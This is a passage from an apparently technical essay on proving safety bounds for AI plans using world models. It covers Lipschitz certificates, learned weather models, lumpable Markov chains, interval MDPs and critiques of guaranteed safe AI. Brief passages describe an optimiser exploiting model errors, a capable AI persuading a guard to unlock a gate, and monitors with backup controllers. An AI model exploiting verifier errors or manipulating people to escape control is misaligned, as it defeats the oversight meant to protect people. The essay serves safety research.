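An accurate estimate gives no such protection. Suppose the limit is 8 units of harm, and a program searches 1,000 plans that would each do 10. A model estimates each plan's harm with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Someone who picked one plan at random would wrongly approve it only about 2.3 per cent of the time. But about 23 of the 1,000 plans will appear to comply, and a program searching for a compliant plan will almost certainly find one of them, even though it breaks the limit.

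Now suppose the error can never exceed 3, and the verifier adds 3 to every estimate. All 1,000 plans then have bounds of at least 10, so it rejects them all. In general, let u(a) be a bound that is at least as large as the true harm h(a) for every available action a. Then

u(a) ≤ c implies h(a) ≤ c

however the optimiser chose a.

The mathematics behind the safe horizon can supply such a margin. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the model's prediction of any policy's total is wrong by at most 1. If the total measures harm, adding 1 to the prediction gives a sound upper bound on harm, even though the model is exploitable. At a horizon of 100, the margin would be nearly 50 when the total can't exceed 100, so the bound would rule out most useful plans. As with the error rates in the first section, an average over past data can't replace δ.

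*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes two existing methods that also plan cautiously. Robust planning chooses the plan whose worst result across a set of possible models is best, and its bound is sound only if the set includes the real world. MOReL treats any transition the model is very uncertain about as leading to a state the system can't leave, which discourages plans that rely on such transitions. This depends on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are unreliable. For Thompson's chip, a set of digital models with every possible cell delay would still have been too small, because in none of them could a cell affect the output without a connection to it.

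## Learned models of drones and weather: certifying smoothness

Many world models today are neural networks trained on records of how a system behaved. A planner that searches such a model needs a bound on how wrong the model can be after many steps. That bound depends partly on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in its input can change its predictions. Engineers can inspect a network's formula, so they can sometimes prove an upper limit on this constant.

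The first case is a small drone coming in to land. Its controller works with coarse variables such as height, velocity, tilt and rotor speed. The fine-grained state includes the motion of the air around the drone, and the harm is a crash. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant helps prevent a crash only if the network's error is also limited.

### A capped model of the air

Close to the ground, a drone's own downdraught increases its lift, so a drone whose controller ignores this effect has trouble reaching the floor. The standard formulas assume steady airflow, which is rare in practice. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, trained a network to predict the extra force from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and rotor speeds. For the training data, an expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram drone by hand at various heights for about six minutes. The controller subtracts the predicted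 force from the force it commands the rotors to produce.

A network that reacts too sharply could make the controller change the rotor speeds violently. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues used *spectral normalisation*. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W, and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let σ(W) be the largest factor by which W can stretch any input. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so

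L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₙ)

During training, the program rescales every table so that this product equals a chosen cap. This network had five tables, so a cap of 32 would allow each a stretch of 2.

The cap is needed because of a circular calculation. The controller needs the predicted force to choose the rotor speeds, but the force depends on the rotor speeds. It therefore uses the prediction for the previous rotor speeds, which is wrong by at most L times the change in speed. Let s combine the drone's errors in position and velocity, and suppose the change in rotor speed is never more than ρ|s|. If K is the strength of the controller's correction, m the drone's mass and ε the largest error in the network's force, then

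m × d|s|/dt ≤ −(K − Lρ)|s| + ε

As with the contracting systems in the section on cars, |s| settles at or below ε ÷ (K − Lρ). The position error is then at most this value divided by Λ, another controller setting.

Suppose ε is 0.3 newtons, K is 3 and Λ is 2. If Lρ is 0.5, the drone ends up within 6 centimetres of its intended path. If Lρ is 2.5, the limit is 30 centimetres, and if Lρ is 3, the proof gives no limit.

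In the landing tests, the learned force reduced the final height error from 13 centimetres to zero and sideways drift by up to 90 per cent, compared with a similar controller without it. When the drone followed an ellipse that passed partly over a table, its height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Shi and colleagues also report that a version without spectral normalisation could give the drone unexpected commands and crash it. That supports the cap, though they don't say how often it happened.

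The proof assumes ε is given. Shi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that networks tend to do well on new data resembling their training data, but that observation concerns typical errors and doesn't bound the worst case. They also compared the networks at descent speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, faster than any in the training data. The capped network's predictions were much smoother at those speeds, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

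Members of the same group later built Neural-Swarm, which predicts the forces between drones that fly close together, and Neural-Fly, which adapts to changing wind. Both use spectral normalisation, and both stability proofs again assume that the learned model's error is bounded.

### Certifying a network that already exists

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, even for shallow ReLU networks, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes. Engineers therefore settle for upper bounds. The product of the layers' stretches is the cheapest, but it can be much too high. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

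f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This function is the absolute value of x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer adds the two outputs, which can also stretch distances by √2, so the product of the two factors is 2. This product is too high because it assumes both neurons respond fully at once, when one is always off.

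Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because any network with one hidden ReLU layer that computes |x| has a product of at least 2. A designer who caps the product at 1 therefore excludes |x|, even though it is smooth enough.

A method called LipSDP takes account of how the neurons behave together. Suppose x changes by d, so the two neurons' inputs change by d and −d, and let their outputs change by a and b. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, which means that ad − a² and −bd − b² can't be negative. Now

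d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2(ad − a²) + 2(−bd − b²)

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output can't change by more than the input did. This proves the constant is at most 1, which is its exact value. For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers (here, the two 2s) that give the lowest limit on the constant. The search is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem with standard solvers.

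The program grows with the number of layers, and the computation needed to solve it rises steeply. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits it into small problems and solves them one layer at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A planner may need a bound only for a certain region of inputs, so the method also works out the range of values that each neuron can receive from that region. If x is between 2 and 4, for example, the first neuron in the network above is always on and the second is always off, so the network's output is simply x. Xu and Sivaranjani found that for very small regions the bound comes close to the network's actual slope at the centre.

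| Method | Limit for f(x) = \|x\| | Proven? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer stretches | 2 | yes | often far too high |
| LipSDP | 1 | yes | expensive for deep networks |
| Local bound for x between 2 and 4 | 1 | yes, in that region | lapses outside the region |
| Largest slope in a random sample | 1 | no | can miss steep places |

An estimate from samples can be too low even when it looks as good as a proven limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled slopes, works on large networks and is often accurate but gives no formal certificate. Suppose a network is steep in only one ten-thousandth of its input range. A thousand random samples would miss that part about nine times in ten, but a planner that scores better where the network is steep would search for it.

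The proven limits involve a similar trade-off between speed and tightness. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE, the predecessor of Xu and Sivaranjani's method, is nearly as tight as LipSDP in experiments, while ECLipsE's fastest version is usually looser. Because solvers make rounding errors, Xu and Sivaranjani's program checks each solution and switches to a direct formula if the check fails. A fully rigorous certificate would also have to bound the rounding error in that check.

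A designer can instead build the limit into the network, as Kushner and colleagues did with the direction of insulin's effect. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning* describes architectures whose weights automatically satisfy a LipSDP condition, but these need careful design. Imposing the condition during training scales poorly beyond small networks.

No large video model or latent world model appears to have a certified Lipschitz constant. (A latent world model predicts in an internal code instead of physical quantities.) Size is one obstacle, since learned weather models already have about 30 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Many large models also use *attention*, which multiplies parts of the input by one another. Like the function x², attention gets steeper as its inputs grow, so in its standard form it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A local bound is still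 possible if the inputs stay within a known range.

A certificate for a latent model would also measure distance between the model's codes rather than between the real states they represent. Suppose a robot's model gives almost the same code to a clear path and to a path with a hidden obstacle. The two codes can stay close at every later step while the robot on the obstructed path crashes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a code can contain everything needed to predict reward and still omit something needed to choose a safe action.

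### Errors over many steps

A planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. Let f be the real change in one step and g the model's version. Suppose the model's Lipschitz constant is L and its one-step error is at most e at every real state along the way. If the prediction is already wrong by E, the next error has two parts. The model stretches the old error to at most LE, and it adds a new error of at most e. Starting from the correct state, the errors after one, two and three steps are therefore at most e, e(1 + L) and e(1 + L + L²). After n steps,

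E ≤ e × (Lⁿ − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

or simply ne if L is 1. The leaky window in the first section was a case of this formula, with L at 0.9 and then at 1.1.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5e | 10e | 16e | 1,023e |
| 50 | 9.9e | 50e | 1,164e | about 10¹⁵e |
| 100 | just under 10e | 100e | about 138,000e | about 10³⁰e |

Suppose a model of a drone is wrong by at most 1 centimetre per step, and a 50-step plan keeps the drone's predicted position at least half a metre from a wall. With L at 0.9, the drone can be at most 10 centimetres from its predicted position, so the plan is safe. With L at 1.1, the limit is almost 12 metres, so the certificate can't show that the plan is safe, even though the model may be very good.

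A loose certificate raises the error limit, just as a bad model does. If the network that computes |x| were a model of one step, its error after 50 steps would be at most 50e. An engineer who knew only the product of its layer stretches would use L = 2 and get a limit about 20 trillion times higher.

Constants below 1 are also hard to obtain. Two objects drifting freely at slightly different speeds move apart. If a model measures position in metres and velocity in metres per second, this drift alone gives an L of about 1.05 for steps of a tenth of a second. For L to fall below 1, something such as friction or a controller has to pull the states together. If a controller does this, the certificate must cover the model and the controller as one system.

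The formula also requires e to hold wherever the plan takes the real system. This is harder to ensure when a search chooses the plan, for the reasons given in the theorems on exploitable models.

### Weather models without a butterfly effect

The bound uses the model's Lipschitz constant, which can be quite different from the real system's. Weather forecasting is the best-studied example. The coarse variables are winds, temperatures and pressures on a global grid, and the fine-grained state includes every cloud and gust. The harm is a dangerous storm that the forecast misses or rules out.

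According to physical theory, tiny errors in the starting state grow extremely fast inside storm clouds, spread outwards, and after about two weeks affect even the largest weather patterns. This *butterfly effect* is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which errors double at a steady rate. If errors doubled once a day, each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the first measurements would add ten days to a forecast. With the butterfly effect, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement adds less time than the one before.

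Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this on Pangu-Weather, a network trained on 39 years of reconstructed past weather. They ran it from many slightly different starting states and measured how far the predicted winds spread apart. They did the same with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics.

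When the starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, ICON and Pangu behaved much alike. When Selz and Craig made the differences a thousand times smaller, the variance of the winds in the most detailed ICON runs grew by a factor of about 100,000 in the first 12 hours. In Pangu, it grew by a factor of 3.1 in three days. By then, the spread in Pangu's winds was about 300 times too small.

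Standard accuracy scores didn't reveal this. Both models' three-day wind forecasts had typical errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second, and Pangu's were slightly smaller. A Lipschitz certificate wouldn't have revealed it either. It might have correctly shown that nearby states stay close together in Pangu, but a forecaster could have mistaken this for a fact about the atmosphere.

If errors grow ever faster the smaller they are, the atmosphere has no finite Lipschitz constant over any period long enough for that growth. A model with a small constant can still be useful, but its error e must then include all the effects of the growth it leaves out.

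In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six models, some with very different designs. Some, such as Pangu and the much larger Aurora, showed no fast growth. Others did, but it was numerical noise spread across the map instead of growth concentrated in areas of heavy rain. Two of these, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast growth when run on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. As with the verified image classifiers, the same weights behaved differently on different hardware. An engineer who tested only the growth rate could have mistaken rounding errors for a physical effect.

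In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. All four correctly showed errors spreading to larger scales over time, but they reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this second finding is limited, because at scales of about 400 kilometres three of the models started with as much spread as the weather allows. Only the fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, had room for its spread to grow, and it did not grow. The forecasts also started on 26 June 2021, the same date used in both studies by Selz and Craig.

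### Why the smooth models forecast well

Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause, because records of past weather are never accurate enough to show what a tiny difference would have done. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem more specifically to *coarse-graining*, the removal of small and fast details from the data.

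They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data of varying detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts but had no butterfly effect, and errors in them grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The network trained on the full detail reproduced fast error growth much like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

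The same trade-off appeared in Pangu, which has four versions with different time steps. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, as in the physical model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only two days, compared with 9.3 days for 24-hour steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this faster growth is the real butterfly effect, because it wasn't concentrated where it rained and the model produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

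They also trained networks to simulate the weather backwards in time. Physical models fail at this almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing those processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. A network trained on real weather records still predicted the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, because it had learned a version of the weather smooth enough to reverse.

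Smoothness therefore helps these models forecast large weather patterns. The training data include the average effect of clouds on the wider flow, so a network can learn that effect without reproducing the clouds' rapid error growth. A designer who wanted the lowest possible Lipschitz constant would also favour coarse data, and could certify a very low constant for a model that leaves out the harmful details.

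Two points weaken the case against the learned models. First, nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly, because that would take a second Earth. The evidence for it comes from theory and other computer models. Second, the effect matters little for average forecasts today, though it may already matter in some extreme weather. Selz and Craig estimate that it would start to dominate only if measurement errors fell to 10 to 20 per cent of their current level. Claims that a forecast will be reliable once measurements improve are therefore much less secure than claims about tomorrow's forecast.

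### Exact totals and local errors

The amount of kinetic energy at each scale doesn't determine where that energy goes. Chen and colleagues also found that the purely learned models had realistic amounts at each scale but did not show the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones.

Engineers can make a network conserve a total exactly by having it predict the flow between neighbouring grid cells, so that whatever leaves one cell enters the next, or by correcting its output afterwards. Suppose a network predicts the amount of water in each of ten connected tanks, and gets nine right but overestimates the tenth by 10 litres. Spreading the correction evenly subtracts 1 litre from each prediction. The total is then exact, but the nine predictions that were right are now 1 litre too low, and the tenth is still 9 litres too high.

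A global conservation law is a single equation, so on a grid with a million cells it leaves 999,999 numbers free for each quantity. If the quantity can't be negative, the total also limits every cell, but as loosely as a national cap limits every power plant. Predicting flows allows a tighter local limit, but only if something also restricts the flows. If at most 2 litres can pass through each of a tank's two pipes in one step, the tank's content can't change by more than 4 litres, whatever the network predicts elsewhere.

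*Hamiltonian neural networks*, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019, conserve energy in another way. The network learns a formula E for the energy in terms of positions q and momenta p, and the model then moves according to

dq/dt = ∂E/∂p and dp/dt = −∂E/∂q

The energy E changes at the rate (∂E/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂E/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel, so E stays constant. However, E is the energy the network has learned, which may differ from the real energy, and a simulation that advances in finite time steps conserves E only approximately. A pendulum model could therefore swing forever at nearly the right height while its timing drifts further from the real pendulum's with every swing.

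### Contact, fracture and switching

Heat flow and steady flight are smooth, but many ordinary events are not. If two identical balls fall a thousandth of a second apart, hit the floor at 3 metres per second and bounce without losing speed, one is briefly moving up while the other is still moving down, so their velocities differ by 6 metres per second. Dropping them closer together shortens this moment without reducing the difference. Fracture is worse because the difference lasts. A glass shelf may hold a load just below its limit for years but shatter under a load just above it. That limit depends on scratches too small for most models to include.

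Switches can do the same by design. In the office from the first section, each heater adds 4 degrees in an hour if its room is below 19. Rooms at 18.9 and 19.1 degrees end the hour at 22.9 and 19.1, so a difference of 0.2 degrees becomes 3.8 and L is at least 19. For rooms at 18.999 and 19.001 degrees, the ratio of final to initial difference is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the two starting temperatures approach 19 from opposite sides, so no finite L covers every pair.

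A smooth model of a jump has an unavoidable error. Suppose the upward force on a drone dropped suddenly by 4 newtons at the edge of a table. A continuous model predicts almost the same force just on either side of the edge, so it must be wrong by about 2 newtons or more on at least one side. More training data can't reduce this error. If the model's force can change by at most 10 newtons per metre, the model must also be wrong by at least 1 newton at one or more of any two points that are on opposite sides of the edge and less than 20 centimetres apart. Lowering the cap on L increases the distance over which such errors are unavoidable, so the cap that keeps old errors from growing can also increase the new error at each step.

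Real air doesn't change quite so abruptly. In Shi and colleagues' table experiment, the capped network showed a clear boundary at the table's edge, while the uncapped one did not. The cap evidently allowed that transition, and this kind of test is a sensible check for any capped model.

How much of the world is smooth depends on the task. A drone in open air may go minutes without a sudden event, while a walking robot has one at every step. Engineers often divide systems with sudden events into smooth pieces and certify each piece separately. Where the timing of a switch between pieces is uncertain, they follow both the case where it has happened and the case where it hasn't, so each uncertain switch can double the number of cases.

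Even a landing drone's flight ends with one of these events, when its feet touch the floor. The equations in the Neural Lander proof include the forces from gravity, the rotors and the air, but not the force from the floor. The proof therefore applies only until touchdown and doesn't cover whether the drone then settles or tips over.

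## The proposal to verify AI against sound abstractions of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious world model than the landing drone's. It comes with a proof that it includes everything the laws of physics allow the real system to do. A verifier would check an AI system's plans against this model before anyone carried them out.

The coarse variable is the state of the world model, such as a range of temperatures in a chemical plant. The fine-grained state is the full physical state, down to the molecules. The harm might be an explosion or a poisonous drug, depending on the application. A proof about the coarse states rules out unacceptable harm only if the model includes every physical behaviour and the level of harm is acceptable in every physical state that corresponds to a coarse state the plan can reach.

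### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by scientists |
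| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the safety proof covers all possible worlds |

Learned weather models such as Pangu would be at Level 1. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

For Level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues consider today's physical theories completely accurate in some domains. For example, quantum gravity seems irrelevant to current AI systems. The safety specification would have to keep the system within those domains. They expect computation to be a main difficulty and suggest building models in layers, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Each layer would need a proof that it includes every behaviour of the layer below.

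### What the definition requires

Let X be the set of physical states. The real dynamics f gives, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. Let A be the set of abstract states, let a(x) be the abstract states that describe x, and let g be the abstract dynamics. Dalrymple and colleagues call the abstraction sound if

f # a ⪯ a # g

Here # means "followed by" and ⪯ means roughly "is included in". On the left, the system takes a real step and an engineer describes the result abstractly. On the right, the engineer describes the current state abstractly and the abstract model takes the step. The right side must include every outcome that is possible on the left. Astrée meets a similar condition for each step of a program, but without probabilities.

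Suppose every physical state has exactly one abstract description and g gives one distribution for each abstract state. The right-hand side then contains a single distribution, and the left-hand side must equal it. All physical states with the same abstract description must therefore have the same probability of moving to each abstract state. If these probabilities differ, the model can still be sound by returning a set of distributions that covers them all, which the framework's general definition of a world model allows.

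The inequality concerns only how the system moves, not harm. The *Ehrenfest model*, a standard model of diffusing gas, shows why that matters. It has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The coarse variable z is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

Suppose one of ten molecules is toxic and a person breathes the air on the left. A model can exactly predict the probabilities for z, the number of molecules on the left, but z = 1 includes the state in which the only molecule there is the toxic one. The specification therefore has to apply the fibre test from the first section and confine the plan to abstract states whose worst-case harm is acceptable, which leaves only z = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to have enough detail to express the specification, which in this case means tracking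 the toxic molecule separately.

### When a coarse model is exact

A *Markov chain* is a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities P(x, y) of moving from x to y. It is *strongly lumpable* for a given grouping of its states into cells if, for every pair of cells C and D,

Σ P(x, y) over all y in D is the same for every x in C

The coarse model's probabilities are then exact, whichever state in C the system starts from. The gas passes this test, because z falls with probability qz/n and rises with probability q(n − z)/n. With ten molecules, 11 coarse states can replace 1,024 detailed ones.

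A small change to the gas means that the number of molecules on the left no longer gives an exact model. Suppose five molecules are light and move with probability 0.9 when picked, while the other five are heavy and move with probability 0.1. If five molecules are on the left, the chance that one leaves is 0.45 when they are all light and 0.05 when they are all heavy. Counting light and heavy molecules separately makes the model exact again, with 36 states. If the probabilities ranged only from 0.50 to 0.51, the chance would be between 0.25 and 0.255, so the simple count would nearly lump.

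Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop a more general theory of coarse variables that follow their own rules. A coarse variable Z is *informationally closed* if knowing the details X wouldn't improve predictions of its future:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I measures how much information one quantity provides about another. Z is *causally closed* if all the differences in X that matter for Z's future are visible in Z itself, so that someone can control Z without looking at the details. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two properties are equivalent. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who changes a computer's behaviour without tracking its electrons. As the attacks on processor caches show, this works for a program's results but not necessarily for its timing.

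A weaker property, computational closure, can hold when a chain is only weakly lumpable, meaning that the coarse model is memoryless only for certain starting distributions. According to Rosas and colleagues, moving the system away from its usual long-run distribution can then destroy the property. An AI system's plan may do that, so a safety argument needs strong lumpability. Causal closure also guarantees the effects of interventions only if X contains everything relevant. If the data omit some influence, a pattern that held while people only observed the system can fail once a machine acts on it.

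Rosas and colleagues find exact closure in several models besides the gas:

- the total energy of a set of magnetic spins, if swapping spins leaves the energy unchanged;
- the group that a random walker is in, on a network whose links have one strength within groups and another between them;
- the number of people at each location in some simulations of refugee movements.

In all of these models, the parts within a group are interchangeable. This assumption is reasonable for molecules of the same gas but much less so for refugees, who differ in health, money and family ties. The models also illustrate a theory and aren't a sample of real systems, so they can't show how often real systems can be lumped. An engineer can't try every grouping either, because five states can be grouped in 52 ways and 20 states in about 52 trillion. There are better search algorithms, but they can't find an exact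 grouping if none exists.

### From exact matches to error bounds

*Bisimulation* extends exact matching to systems with choices. It pairs the states of two systems so that paired states look the same and, whenever either system takes a step from a paired state, the other can take a matching step, with the resulting states also paired. For a Markov chain, which has no choices, this amounts to strong lumpability plus the requirement that all states in a cell look the same.

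Two delivery robots can follow the same routes without being bisimilar. Suppose one chooses left or right when it reaches a junction, while the other makes that choice at the depot and can't change it later. They aren't bisimilar because a supervisor who spots an obstacle at the junction can redirect only the first robot.

*Simulation* requires the abstract model to match every step of the underlying system, but not the reverse, so the model may have extra steps, as any sound abstraction may. This is enough to prove that something bad never happens, but not that an escape route exists, because the model's emergency stop might be one of the extra steps.

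In 2007, Antoine Girard and George Pappas set out *approximate* bisimulation, in which paired states may differ by up to a fixed error ε. Suppose a tank's temperature moves halfway to the heater's setting every minute, and the abstract model rounds temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree. Each step halves the old error and adds at most 0.05 degrees, so by the error formula for learned models, the total never exceeds 0.1 degrees. If the tank must stay below 80 degrees, keeping the model below 79.9 is enough. Engineers usually need incremental stability, meaning that old errors shrink, because otherwise no fixed ε would work.

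### A pump with a hidden fault

When the states in a cell behave differently and no small ε exists, a model can give ranges of probabilities. Suppose a factory's sensors can't distinguish a pump with a good bearing from one with a worn bearing, so one abstract state, "pump running", covers both. The good pump fails with probability 0.01 a day and the worn pump with probability 0.05.

An engineer might use the average, 0.03. Over ten days, the averaged model gives a failure probability of

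1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

For a worn pump, the true figure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

This is also the lowest sound upper bound for a pump in unknown condition. The averaged figure would be correct if the pump's condition were drawn at random each day. But a worn pump stays worn, and an AI system that saves money by using worn pumps would make the worst case routine. If the factory accepts a risk of 0.30, it would wrongly approve a worn pump using the averaged model, but would reject both kinds using the sound bound. A vibration sensor that detects wear would split the cell into good and worn pumps, lowering the bound for good pumps to about 0.10.

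An *interval Markov decision process* applies this idea to many cells and a choice of actions. For each cell and action, it gives a minimum and maximum probability of moving to every other cell. To make the model sound, an engineer must show that these ranges contain the true probabilities for every physical state in the cell. The verifier then uses the worst probabilities that fit the ranges and add up to 1.

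Suppose one action can lead to three cells.

| Next cell | Allowed probability | Highest chance of later failure | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Caution | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Clear | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The verifier starts with the lowest allowed probabilities, which add up to 0.6. It assigns as much as possible of the remaining 0.4 to the most dangerous cell and the rest to the next most dangerous. The failure probability is then at most 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.193. Working backwards from the last step, the verifier repeats this for every cell and picks the action with the lowest bound. The bound can be loose, because there may be no physical state with this combination of probabilities.

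Smaller cells usually tighten the ranges, but they also increase the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, three variables require a thousand cells and 12 require a trillion. Halving the cell width in all 12 dimensions multiplies that number by 4,096. Sound abstraction has been more successful with software, including Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, because a program's rules are all written down and analysts can adapt the abstraction to them.

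Critics of guaranteed safe AI therefore doubt that anyone could check a useful model of the world. A verifier that samples detailed states will miss some, and one that uses a learned coarse model depends on the quality of the coarse-graining. Supporters answer that a verifier can produce a sound probability bound in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose to justify a plan, the AI system isn't allowed to carry it out, so supporters expect the approach to fail by being useless rather than dangerous. That holds only while people accept the refusals, and a company whose verifier rejects every profitable plan will be tempted to narrow the ranges without good evidence.

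### Missing facts about the world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, describes an objection by Andrew Dickson. He argues that proofs can apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that they would need detailed data about the world's initial conditions. For example, when engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, their proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing or a defective transistor.

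Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the approach, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

On initial conditions, the post replies that a model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature, so an engineer can start from ranges. But ranges can widen as the system changes, as they did in the glucose predictions of de Pereda and colleagues. The post accepts such a limit, recommending the approach for domains that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate.

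Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough for safety, because some facts don't follow from physical laws. Whether a molecule is toxic to people, for example, depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. Scientists would have to infer it from observations and allow for what they don't know. A Level 4 model of a drug would therefore combine a proof about physics with an empirical claim about bodies, and the guarantee would be only as strong as that claim.

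The disagreement is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed requiring these machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of human DNA does.

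The post replies that one could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Each check would involve a patch of membrane with a radius of only about 100 nanometres. The test is coarse and errs on the safe side, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

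The test is a good example of choosing a coarse variable to suit the harm, but it covers only infection. DNA can be harmful in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin that microbes could produce. The test also needs a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable limit on how strongly each pair can interact. The post acknowledges that the wider defence it builds on this idea is too hard for current technology.

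### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one tool among several. His general objection to the framework is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

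He also points out that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. This objection is less damaging to the framework, because the verifier can check each plan the AI produces, such as a short program or a schedule for a power grid, without analysing the AI itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee to match. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. Third, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

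The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest of these. A driver can reliably cross a city without predicting the traffic, by watching and correcting along the way. An AI system could reach a harmful goal in the same way, even if its verifier had no useful forecast of the side effects. The argument about assumptions is sound but limited. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than the hidden ones behind ordinary testing, but they aren't necessarily more likely to be true.

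Some of the assumptions concern hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to address this by building simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs based on physics, protecting them against tampering, and combining them into larger verified systems. Engineers would design each part to be easy to verify, so they wouldn't need to model arbitrary machines, but this doesn't help with the parts of the world that nobody designed.

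People are the hardest part of the world to model soundly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do this for human psychology, which a capable AI system might exploit. If the model allows a guard to do anything, including unlocking the gate for the AI system, it is sound, but no one can use it to prove that the gate stays shut. Excluding that behaviour means assuming that the guard can't be persuaded. The post itself says the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

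### Monitors, short guarantees and spare choices

Some abstractions work well without proof. The post describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. The post suggests that a monitor could compare such a model with incoming data and hand control to a cautious backup when the two don't match.

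Another critic, quoted in a comment on the same post, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee existed. But the guarantee is relative to the model, so a monitor is still useful for checking whether the model fits, provided it detects a mismatch early enough for the backup to act.

The same arrangement can shorten the proof, because the verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so the backup could still rescue the system, not that the main controller is safe forever. Since the proof claims that a rescue is possible, it must rely on moves the backup can really make, not on extra moves that exist only in the abstract model.

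The risks allowed by short guarantees also accumulate. If the factory renews its approval every day, the risk for a pump in unknown condition is at most 0.05 each day, but the bound over ten days is still 0.40. Daily approval reduces the risk only if the factory learns something between approvals, such as that the bearing has started to vibrate.

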